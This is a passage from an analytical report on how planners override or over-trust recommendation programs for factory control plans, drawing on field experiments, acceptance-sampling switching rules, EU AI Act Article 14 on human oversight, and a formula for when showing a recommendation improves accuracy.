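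Planning decisions are also much rarer. A student in the flight simulator encountered 12 of the aid's errors in just over an hour. A planner who gets 50 recommendations a year from an equally unreliable program would get six wrong ones, and might learn of the errors months later from customer complaints, or never. Planners therefore have little chance to learn from experience when the program tends to be wrong, and may come to trust it because they have not yet heard about its errors.

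A plant could make up for this with practice cases drawn from past situations for which the complaints have already come in. Planners would see a mixture of good and bad recommendations and learn the outcome right after each decision. An afternoon of practice could expose them to more errors than several years of normal work. The cases should include different kinds of error, such as a source case with the wrong wire and a plan that looked successful only because the plant had inspected less.

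Practice may do less to prevent omission errors, since training didn't reduce them in the simulator. IATF 16949 requires scheduled reviews, which offer some protection against these errors because they take place whether or not the program has raised an alarm.

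## Field evidence on planners who override recommendations

A plant that trains its planners to distrust a program may lose the benefit of the program's good recommendations. Several companies have recorded how often employees reject a program's advice, and some have run experiments to measure what they lose when this happens. The employees forecast demand, ordered food, set prices or packed boxes. None of them planned inspections, so the lessons for control plans below are inferences.

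### How to tell whether an override helped

Overrides are easiest to evaluate in demand forecasting. In many supply-chain companies, a program forecasts demand and a planner then adjusts the forecast to allow for something unusual. Actual sales later show how far off each number was. If the program forecast 100, the planner changed this to 120 and customers bought 115, the planner cut the error from 15 to 5.

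Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Planners also got the direction wrong more often when they adjusted upwards, which suggests a general bias towards optimism. The size of the adjustment also mattered, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, cite the study as a case in which only large deviations were good. A planner who has just heard about a cancelled order will probably make a large change, while a small change may be tinkering.

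Most overrides are harder to judge because the company sees only the result of the action it took. Suppose a program recommends sampling the crimps from 100 presses. Sampling would let 10 bad crimps a month escape from each of 80 presses, and 100 from each of the other 20, where terminals from a new supplier are splitting. The planners know about the supplier, so they reject the recommendation for those 20 presses and measure every crimp, which reduces escapes to 20 per press. The company then records 10 escapes per press where planners accepted the recommendation and 20 where they overrode it. Overriding seems to double the number of escapes, but it prevented 80 a month on each of the 20 presses.

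Planners choose which recommendations to reject, and the rejected ones differ from the rest, which creates a selection problem. The cleanest solution is to choose at random whether the company follows the planner or the program.

### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A program recommended removing certain parts from stores, and the company's merchants could decide to keep them. For each part, the company followed the program's recommendation in some randomly chosen stores and the merchants' decision in the others. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining parts but increased it for parts in the growth stage of their life cycle. A new part has a short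 sales history, so a merchant may well know something about it that the data doesn't show yet.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found that profitability was 4.92% higher when merchants could override the program's forecasts than when they could not. The merchants changed the expected demand, which an algorithm then used to work out how much stock to hold. Perhaps merchants are better at judging demand than at weighing it against the cost of stock. This is only a guess, since the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

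The idea is still useful for control planning. A planner who hears about split terminals could raise the expected nonconformity rate and have the program search for a new match, instead of rejecting the recommendation. The program would need to store this expected rate separately from the measured one so that the planner's guess doesn't enter the library as measured data.

An adjustment doesn't help just because the person is right more often than not. Kesavan and colleagues show why in their appendix. If ε is the error in the program's forecast and η is the merchant's change, the error afterwards is ε + η, and its variance is

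var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The merchant's changes add their own variance, var(η). The covariance is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes reduce the overall variance only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

For example, suppose every forecast is off by 10 units, half of them too high and half too low, and a merchant changes each by 10. A change in the right direction leaves no error, and one in the wrong direction leaves an error of 20. If the merchant picks the right direction three times out of four, the average squared error is 0.25 × 400 = 100, the same as without the changes.

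The merchants in the experiment did much better than this. Their changes added about 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance, which counts twice, was about −2,065, so the total fell by 1,768.

The gain from overrides was spread very unevenly across products, though. Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten equal groups by the gross margin each had earned the year before. The top group produced 66% of the total gain, and the top two together produced 97%. In three of the lower groups the program did better alone, although the evidence for one of these was weak. If merchants had adjusted only the top three groups, the gain would have been about 7% larger and they could have left 70% of the products alone. This rule probably looks somewhat better than it is, because the groups were picked after the results were known.

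The merchants didn't concentrate on the products where their changes were useful. They changed the forecasts for 82% of established high-margin products and 79% of established low-margin ones. But their changes to the high-margin forecasts were larger, averaging 17% compared with 13% for the low-margin ones.

### Old habits at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, introduced a program that recommends prices for its clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the program raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers who set prices earned more when revenue was higher, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations without being required to.

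In the autumn-winter 2010 sales, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the program's pricing recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%. When managers departed from the recommendations, they mostly charged less. The median price cut the program recommended was zero, and the median cut the managers made was about 20%.

Before the program was introduced, managers cut a price when the stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, or when merging two price groups would leave them fewer prices to set. The program was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers kept following their old approach. For each extra week the stock would take to sell out, the chance of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points in Zara's own stores and 1.0 in franchises.

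A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two groups. For each additional price group within a type of clothing, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The managers of Zara's own stores all worked at headquarters, where colleagues could compare them. They may have wanted to prove themselves. A control planner with thirty lines to finish might therefore fall back on the old plan or approve everything the program recommends, and it is hard to predict which.

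In 2011 Zara began showing managers on screen how much revenue they were earning relative to the original value of the stock. This made no measurable difference to whether they followed the program. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week a year earlier, and adherence among franchises rose by about 9.5 points relative to Zara's own stores. The first figure may have meant little to managers without something to compare it with.

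Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no true control group, and the managers of its own stores had asked for the changes. The franchise managers who had followed the program least increased their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 5. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, just as a press tends to improve after an unusually bad month, but this can't explain the rise in the franchises' average.

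The study also doesn't measure what each override cost. Revenue improved as adherence rose, but fashions and economies changed during the same three years. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were good. For a control planner, the equivalent of Zara's second change would be to show this year's escaped defects for a press next to last year's, instead of this year's number alone.

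### Ordering less after running out

Supermarket staff made a mistake that control planners could easily repeat. They cut recommended orders more often after a product had run out, when one would expect them to order more. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examined orders for packaged meat and ready meals at an upmarket European chain, where a program proposes each order and a member of staff confirms or changes it. Staff ordered less than the program proposed 21% of the time when the product had run out during the previous week, compared with 15% when it had stayed in stock.

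The study attributes this to censorship bias. If a store has 20 packs and sells the last one at noon, the records show sales of 20, even if customers would have bought 35. A good program allows for the missing sales and proposes a larger order, which looks excessive to someone who remembers selling 20. A recent stockout made a cut 1.9 percentage points more likely, after adjusting for other influences such as the size of the proposal. Cuts after a recent stockout were also more harmful, with an estimated 37% chance of running out again, compared with 15% for cuts made at other times.

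Because these cuts were not randomly assigned, the researchers used a statistical model that estimates the decision to cut and the risk of a stockout together. The model relies partly on variables that should affect the decision but have no other connection with stockouts. That assumption is doubtful for one of them, hot weather, which surely changes how many ready meals people buy. Other models gave similar results.

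The study then simulated three rules for blocking cuts, using 842 cuts from two other stores, 154 of which had been followed by a stockout.

| Cuts blocked | Number blocked | Had led to a stockout | Change in profit | Change in holding costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| After a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

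A 1% change in profit was worth about four times as much as a 1% change in holding costs. Blocking small cuts would therefore have lost money, and blocking cuts after a stockout would have gained the most. Staff could still have made 85% of their cuts, including those based on something a customer had told them. The calculation depends on forecasts of what the store would have sold and assumes staff wouldn't respond to a blocked cut by making a larger one the next day.

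Light inspection hides bad crimps much as an empty shelf hides demand. In the earlier example of a press that makes 250 bad crimps a month, a plant that measures five of every thousand crimps finds only about one of the bad ones. If the program recommends measuring every crimp, the planner, having seen one bad crimp, may reject the recommendation as excessive. A planning program could require more evidence, such as a fully measured batch, before letting a planner use sampling results to reject heavier inspection.

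### When an override reveals a gap in the program

People sometimes reject advice because the program has left out something that matters. Packers at Alibaba's warehouses in China get instructions on which box to use and how to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers depart from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slows packing.

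Some of these workers deviate from the program's instructions because they have a better solution, which Sun and colleagues call an information deviation. Others deviate because the instructions are too hard to follow, which is called a complexity deviation. For example, a set of items may fit in a small box according to the program, but a worker who can't find the right arrangement will use a larger box. The original program was designed to fill the box and didn't account for how people would behave.

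The researchers changed the program to allow for these deviations and randomly assigned orders to the new or the old version. Sun and colleagues report that, among the packages the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. Telling workers to follow the old instructions might also have reduced overrides, but some workers would still have struggled with the small box.

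A control plan can also leave out a criterion that matters in practice. If operators keep replacing a precise measurement with a quick visual check, the reason may be that the gauge is at the other end of the hall. The recommendation met its own criteria, but they didn't account for the walk to the gauge. Planners who repeatedly reject it for this reason are showing the plant that it needs to move the gauge or add a criterion.

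Not every goal that people pursue belongs in the program, however. Zara's managers wanted fewer prices to set, which made their work easier but didn't increase revenue. If a planner always prefers the previous plan because the customer has already approved it, the plant has to ask why that matters. The planner may be avoiding paperwork, or may know that approval takes six weeks and that the press can't wait.

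Missing information is the strongest argument for allowing overrides. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), a theoretical study, finds that human knowledge can improve an algorithm's decisions even when data is plentiful, if the algorithm lacks knowledge of the field, uses the wrong model or has learned from contaminated data. The 2020 case library may have at least two of these weaknesses, since it doesn't record the terminal supplier and may contain plans that only looked successful.

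### Distrust and the wish for control

People can become reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. According to the summary of their findings in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), people avoided an algorithm after learning that it could err, but may forgive similar mistakes in a person. People who had seen no feedback on the algorithm's performance were indifferent to the superior algorithm or preferred it.

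Losing trust is sometimes rational, though. If a program recommended sampling for aluminium wire based on a copper case, a planner has good reason to doubt its other recommendations for aluminium. Ignoring its advice on copper as well would probably be an overreaction.

In a 2018 paper, the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could make small corrections to its output. Allowing such corrections seems like an easy way to win over reluctant planners. Sele and Chugunova tested how it affects the quality of decisions.

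The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. For each set of five predictions, they chose to get advice from either a statistical model or another person. They knew the two were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the advice unchanged, while others could adjust it as much as they liked.

| | Advice fixed | Advice adjustable |
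|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Participants who could adjust the model's recommendations were keener on the model and more confident, but slightly less accurate. It is not clear that the loss of accuracy mattered in practice. They changed 63% of the recommendations, even though the recommended number was already filled in. More worryingly, they changed only 60% of the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the others, and they changed the worst ones by less.

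The participants may not have been careless, since they saw only the facts about each student that the model used. The worst predictions were presumably for students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing on the screen would have identified those students. The participants therefore had little basis for producing a useful covariance in the variance formula, and their changes mainly added noise.

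A planner who has spoken to the terminal supplier is in a better position to adjust the plan, and the 2020 system would be more useful to this planner if it allowed adjustments. But if a planner knows only the four quality numbers, an adjustment is more likely to make the planner feel better than to improve the plan. The program could prompt the planner to enter a fact it doesn't have before it accepts the change.

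### What a planning program should log

To find out which overrides help, a plant needs to record the recommendation, the final choice, the reason for it and the later result. It should do this for accepted recommendations too, so that it can count the bad ones that planners followed.

The recommendation entry should identify the source case, its distance from the current situation and the program version, so that the plant can tell old advice from new if it later changes the distance formula.

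A planner's final choice is more informative if the planner also recorded a choice before seeing the recommendation. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca couldn't tell whether a manager who followed the program had changed their mind or had already wanted that price. A planner whose initial choices always match the recommendations gains little from the program, and those choices don't show how the planner would react to a bad recommendation.

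Planners should give the reason at the time, before they know how things turned out. Different reasons call for different responses:

| Reason for the override | What a planner might write | What the plant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | "New terminal supplier since Monday" | Add the supplier to the library |
| Missing goal | "No gauge at this press" | Move the gauge or add a criterion |
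| Distrust after an error | "It was wrong about press 4" | Show the program's results on similar presses |
| Wish for control or habit | "We always measure every crimp" | Compare past results with and without full measurement |

Planners may not know or admit why they overrode a recommendation, and few will write "habit". A reason that someone can check, such as a change of supplier, is therefore more useful than "experience". It can also help improve the case library. At Electric Boat, for example, an engineer corrected a valve case by adding the missing manufacturer.

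The result should include the number of bad crimps found, the number inspected and any later complaints. The selection problem remains, but it is easier to handle when the planner inspects more than the program recommended. If the program recommends sampling and the planner measures every crimp instead, the plant can draw samples from the full measurements and work out what the recommended plan would have caught. If the program recommends full measurement and the planner chooses sampling, the plant can't make this comparison because some crimps were never measured. The plant should check these overrides first, by occasionally measuring every crimp in a batch.

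For parts where either plan would be safe and the customer allows both, the plant could also copy the car parts retailer and follow the program on randomly chosen presses. One planner might reject only five recommendations a year, so several plants would have to pool their records to learn anything this way.

A survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies in *Against Your Better Judgment* led to the conclusion that many organizations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles, such as limiting adjustments to quantitative forecasts. With a log, a plant can set such limits where its own overrides have done harm. Without one, it may be tempted to aim for a low override rate, which is easy to measure and says very little:

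| Decisions | Share overridden | Effect of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's packages | 5.8% | Slower packing |
| Supermarket orders | 21% | More stockouts when staff cut orders after running out |
| Prices in Zara's own stores, 2010 | 39% | Probably lower revenue |
| Prices in Zara's franchises, 2010 | 54% | Probably lower revenue |
| Forecasts for established car parts | About 80% | Higher profit on high-margin parts, no clear effect on the others |

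The lowest override rate in the table went with worse results, and the highest went with better ones. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an electronics company whose experts overrode an inventory program more than 80% of the time after a year. Fisher and Raman present this case as a failure to understand how managers behave, but the car parts merchants overrode recommendations about as often and made money.

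The override rate also depends on how much work it takes to reject a recommendation. In the 2020 system, planners who reject one have to rank the scenarios by hand. If the override rate there turned out to be 2%, the first thing to check would be how many planners had wanted to reject a recommendation but decided it wasn't worth the time.

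## Rules on who decides in sampling standards and the EU AI Act

The 2020 system lets planners reject any recommendation, even if doing so is slow. Elsewhere, written rules set what a person may decide. In acceptance sampling, an inspector judges a batch of products, called a lot, from a sample, and the standards fix in advance how to respond to a run of bad lots. The EU's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach for some AI systems, requiring that a person be able to overrule the system in any case.

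### How bad lots tighten inspection

ISO 2859-1 is the international standard for acceptance sampling by counting bad items. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces it to MIL-STD-105, an American military standard. The last full version of the military standard was MIL-STD-105E, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The department cancelled it in February 1995 and referred buyers to civilian standards, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995).

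Both standards rely on an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the highest average share of bad items that the buyer considers satisfactory over a long series of lots. They also have three levels of inspection (normal, tightened and reduced) and switching rules for moving between them.

Suppose a plant makes wire terminals for a car's reading lamp in lots of 1,000, with an AQL of 1%. (An airbag crimp would be a poor example, because the military standard isn't meant for processes that can keep defects down to a few parts per million.) The usual plans in MIL-STD-105E are:

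| Inspection | Terminals measured | Bad terminals allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 2 |
| Tightened | 80 | 1 |
| Reduced | 32 | 2, but finding 2 ends reduced inspection |

Inspection starts at the normal level. It tightens when the inspector rejects two lots out of five or fewer in a row, and returns to normal after five accepted lots in a row. An invented series of lots could go like this:

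| Lots | Inspection | Bad terminals in each sample | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Normal | 1, 4, 0, 3 | Lots 2 and 4 fail, so inspection tightens |
| 5 | Tightened | 2 | The lot fails, though it would have passed normal inspection |
| 6–10 | Tightened | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Five lots pass in a row, so inspection returns to normal |
| 11–20 | Normal | 1 in three of the lots, 0 in the rest | All pass, so reduced inspection becomes possible |
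| 21 | Reduced | 0 | The lot passes |
| 22 | Reduced | 3 | The lot fails, so inspection returns to normal |

If five lots had failed under tightened inspection, the plant would have had to stop using the sampling plans until it corrected the cause.

Reduced inspection has four conditions. The last ten lots must all have passed normal inspection, and their samples must contain no more than a set number of bad items (here 4 out of 800). Production must be steady, and reduced inspection must be "considered desirable".

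SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows the same triggers for tightening inspection and returning to normal. But for reduced inspection, the 1999 edition of the ISO standard replaced the limit on bad items with a switching score, which must reach 30. Under the plan for the lamp terminals, a lot adds 3 points if its sample contains at most one bad terminal, and otherwise resets the score to zero. Lots 11 to 20 therefore qualify for reduced inspection under both standards.

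The two tests can disagree. If each of ten samples contains exactly one bad terminal, the score reaches 30 even though 1.25% of the measured terminals are bad, which is above the AQL. The total of ten bad terminals exceeds the military limit of 4, which would block the switch. This is one reason for a person to look at the record before agreeing to inspect less.

The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a further step, skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector skips whole lots chosen at random. Both the producer and the product must qualify first. The edition is dated January 2026, but Vandenbemden wrote in April that the editors had introduced errors that needed correcting before publication, so a plant should check that it has a corrected copy.

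### Why inspecting less needs consent

The 2026 edition describes tightening inspection as "automatic protection" for the consumer, but leaves reducing it "at the discretion of the responsible authority". That authority could be the supplier's quality department, the customer or an independent body. MIL-STD-1916, an American military standard reproduced by eMilSpec, gives this decision to the government as the buyer.

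Consent is needed only to go below the normal level. Returning from tightened to normal inspection is also a relaxation, but it happens automatically after five accepted lots.

The difference in costs helps explain this. Suppose measuring a lamp terminal costs €0.10 and a bad one that escapes inspection costs €10. Reduced inspection takes 48 fewer measurements per lot, which saves €4.80. Suppose the process then slips and 5% of the terminals are bad. Normal inspection would accept about 23% of such lots, and reduced inspection about 79%. If the plant sorts every lot it rejects, about 27 more bad terminals per lot escape on average under reduced inspection, at a cost of about €270. The plant saves about €50 by sorting fewer lots, so its net loss is about €220 per lot, more than it saved on the previous 45 lots.

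The calculation could give a different result for a test that destroys the part, such as pulling a terminal off its wire to measure how firmly it was attached. Each needless test then wastes a finished product as well as the inspector's time.

A needless tightening is also easier to correct than a mistaken reduction. If the process is good, the next five lots will probably pass and inspection will return to normal. Reduced inspection produces less of the evidence that would expose the mistake. If 5% of terminals are bad, the next sample of 32 has a 52% chance of containing at most one bad terminal, which would keep the plant on reduced inspection.

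Fixed rules also put pressure on the supplier. The 1999 edition, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Procedure for Inspection by Attributes* (2000), is designed to keep quality up through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots. This pressure would be weaker if a supplier could persuade the inspector that two bad lots didn't matter.

In the 2020 system, a planner can reject a recommendation to measure every crimp as easily as one to measure fewer.

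### What fixed rules miss

One objection to switching rules is that they react late. If the share of bad lamp terminals doubles from 1% to 2%, normal inspection still accepts about 78% of lots. Inspection tightens only when two rejections fall close enough together, which takes about 12 lots on average. By then the plant has accepted nine or ten lots at twice the AQL. The rules react much faster to severe problems: with 5% bad terminals, inspection tightens after 2.6 lots on average.

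A more sensitive rule would raise more false alarms. When exactly 1% of terminals are bad, the current rule tightens inspection by chance about once in 145 lots.

The other objection is that the rules ignore context. A planner may hear that the plant has changed its terminal supplier, but the count of rejected lots won't reflect this until bad terminals turn up in the samples. However, MIL-STD-105E requires a return from reduced to normal inspection if production becomes irregular or "other conditions" warrant it, so a planner who hears about the new supplier doesn't have to wait for a rejected lot. The ISO standard also assumes a continuing series from one producer and one production process, and a plant could reasonably treat a new supplier's terminals as the start of a new series.

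People have less freedom to stop a switch to tightened inspection. Suppose a faulty gauge caused the two rejections and only 0.5% of the terminals are actually defective. The plant still needs five accepted lots before it can return to normal inspection. Tightened inspection would reject about 6% of these lots, compared with 1% under normal inspection, so ignoring the planner's explanation does fairly little harm here.

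People also make many of the important decisions before the rules apply. They choose the AQL, decide what counts as a lot and select the sampling plan, which ISO acknowledges takes experience and judgement. If the AQL is too generous, following the switching rules means applying a bad policy consistently.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop or supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. Finally, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, decide not to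 use the system, and stop it while it is running.

Article 14 doesn't specify when an overseer should reject a recommendation, whereas a switching rule specifies what an inspector should do after two bad lots. Article 14 also doesn't distinguish between overriding a system to add a safeguard and overriding it to remove one, so a person could override the system to cancel an inspection that it had rightly recommended.

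These duties don't apply yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates in July 2026 without changing Article 14. The law firm Cooley compares them with the original ones:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
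| Regulated products listed in Annex I and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Adding another control plan to a case library probably wouldn't count as a change in design, but a new way of measuring similarity might.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies were still working on them in November 2026, when the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. Until these are available, a provider has little official help in judging whether, for example, an on-screen warning does enough to counter automation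 bias.

### When a planning program is high-risk

The AI Act covers more than machine learning. Its 2026 amendments include "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI types for the bodies that certify products. A program that recommends plans from past cases could therefore be an AI system under the act, but one that only does the arithmetic for a planner's own comparisons probably isn't.

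Most AI systems aren't high-risk, however. A system falls into the product category if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. A safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or would endanger people or property if it failed. Among other things, the amendments exclude systems used only for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control. A program that recommends how often to check a trim panel for scratches would be exempt.

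The planning program is probably not a safety component even when it is used for airbag crimps. This case is less clear because a bad recommendation could let dangerous crimps through, and the amendments state that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety do qualify as safety components. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require a safety component to be part of the regulated product, or intended to be. A program on a planner's computer is part of neither the car nor the crimping press.

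The guidelines treat detecting the need for an inspection as a safety function if skipping the inspection could lead to harm, but this fits a monitor built into a lift better than a program that plans factory checks. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendments became law, and appears not to have adopted a final version. Even a final version would not be binding, as the companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) makes clear.

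Even if a court took the broader view, Article 14 wouldn't apply directly to a safety component of a car. Cars are covered by Section B of Annex I, where existing product laws take precedence over most of the *EU AI Act*. Under Article 109, however, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain later rules on vehicle safety, so those rules could include a duty of human oversight.

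The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B as well. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

| Program | Likely status | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends checks for scratches on trim panels | Not a safety component | No |
| Recommends sampling for airbag crimps | Probably not a safety component | No |
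| Stops a crimping press when a camera detects a hand | Safety component of machinery | No, the machinery rules will cover it |
| Decides when a technician must inspect a lift's brakes, as part of the lift | Safety component of a lift | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Rates planners' performance by how often they override recommendations | Employment use in Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

A plant that keeps a log of overrides could fall under the last row without realizing it. Using the log to find out when the program is wrong doesn't make the program high-risk. But if the plant buys an AI system to evaluate individual planners from the same log, that system is probably high-risk.

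For an ordinary planning program, the act's main rule concerning people's judgement is the AI literacy duty. Companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended act doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Whether a power to override is enough

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, so the policies can create a false sense of security and make it easier to use faulty algorithms. Agencies and suppliers can also avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error.

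This criticism concerns governments, but the experiments on automation bias give some support for applying it elsewhere. The pilots who shut down a working engine were free to ignore the false fire warning. In a planning program, a large "reject" button would satisfy one part of Article 14 but wouldn't help the planner notice that a recommended plan was based on a different kind of wire.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a narrower legal criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They point out that the act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, a requirement that is hard to enforce and may not reduce the bias itself. The causes can also lie in the workplace, which the provider doesn't control. For example, a plant may give a planner thirty lines to approve before the end of a shift, however clear the provider's display is.

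Article 14, on human oversight, is only one of several safeguards in the EU AI Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, lists others, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Article 14 describes oversight as especially relevant to risks that remain after the other requirements have been met. So if a program for a high-risk use confuses copper wire with aluminium wire, its provider can't rely only on users to catch the mistake.

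The company using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. This partly addresses Laux and Ruschemeier's point about the workplace, since a planner with no time to check a recommendation can hardly oversee it.

These duties weaken the criticism but don't fully answer it. A provider can test the program's accuracy and a company can train its staff without either measuring what share of wrong recommendations people catch. The act doesn't set a minimum for that share. A provider could measure it by planting errors in a realistic exercise. If the overseers caught all 14 planted errors, the provider could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 80% of similar errors under the same conditions.

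## Calculating when a recommendation is worth showing

A planner who catches 80% of wrong recommendations can still do worse than the program alone by rejecting too many right ones. Whether a recommendation improves the final plan depends on four numbers, which a short formula combines: how often the planner accepts right advice, how often the planner accepts wrong advice, how accurate the planner is alone, and how accurate the program is alone.

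### Four numbers and a formula

Let q be the chance that the program recommends the right control scenario, a the chance that the planner accepts a right recommendation, b the chance that the planner accepts a wrong one, and h the chance that the planner picks the right scenario without help. Suppose a planner who rejects a recommendation ranks the scenarios by hand and is then right with the same chance h. The chance that the two together end up with the right scenario is

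q[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − q)(1 − b)h

With the invented values q = 0.9, a = 0.95, h = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the program is right in 900 of 1,000 decisions. The planner accepts 855 of these right recommendations and rejects 45, but finds the right scenario by hand in 36 of the 45, which makes 891 right plans. Of the 100 wrong recommendations, the planner rejects 40 and finds the right scenario for 32. The total is 923 right plans, an accuracy of 0.923, compared with 0.90 for the program alone and 0.80 for the planner alone.

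If b is 0.9 instead, the planner rejects only 10 of the 100 wrong recommendations and corrects 8 of those 10. Accuracy is then 0.899, so the check adds nothing. The break-even point is b = 0.8875, because mistaken rejections lose 9 right plans (45 − 36) and the planner has to reject 11.25 wrong recommendations to regain 9.

The students in the flight simulator followed 65% of false instructions, and that rate would give an accuracy of 0.919 here. Nearly all the pilots shut down a working engine, and that rate would be past the break-even point.

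A plant may also want to know whether to show the recommendation at all or let the planner decide alone. Showing it helps if

q × a(1 − h) > (1 − q) × bh

The left side is the share of plans that the planner would get wrong alone but gets right by accepting good advice. The right side is the share that the planner would get right alone but gets wrong by accepting bad advice. With b = 0.6, recommendations have to be right more than 72% of the time to be worth showing, and with b = 0.9, more than 79%.

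The formula assumes that a planner who rejects a recommendation may still choose it after ranking the scenarios. If there are only two scenarios and the planner always switches to the other one, every rejection of a right recommendation produces a wrong plan. With b = 0.6, accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895, slightly below the 0.9 that the program would achieve alone.

### Why the planner's accuracy may change

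The planner may be less accurate than usual on the cases the program gets wrong. If a change of terminal supplier is missing from both the case library and the planner's own records, the omission will mislead both the program and the planner. Suppose the planner is right 80% of the time overall but only 50% of the time when the program is wrong. Joint accuracy then falls from 92.3% to about 91%, and the break-even value of b falls to 0.85. But a planner who has heard about the new supplier could be more accurate than usual on these cases, so a plant should measure h separately for them if it can.

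Knowing that a program exists can also change how people decide when it gives no advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to do harm. About 11% of the withheld predictions were actually right, to imitate an imperfect filter. The table covers only the predictions that the filter picked out:

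| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad advice prevented the needless treatments but not the missed ones. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. That rise was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, compared with 2 among the others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the absence of advice to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

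A planner could read "no recommendation" as "no extra inspection needed". The program could show why it made no recommendation, such as "no similar past case", and keep the current plan in force until the planner chooses another.

Simulations can miss such effects because researchers must assume how people will react. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, for example, modelled clinicians who always accepted advice about elderly or severely ill patients and accepted it 20% of the time for other patients.

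### Counting the cost of each mistake

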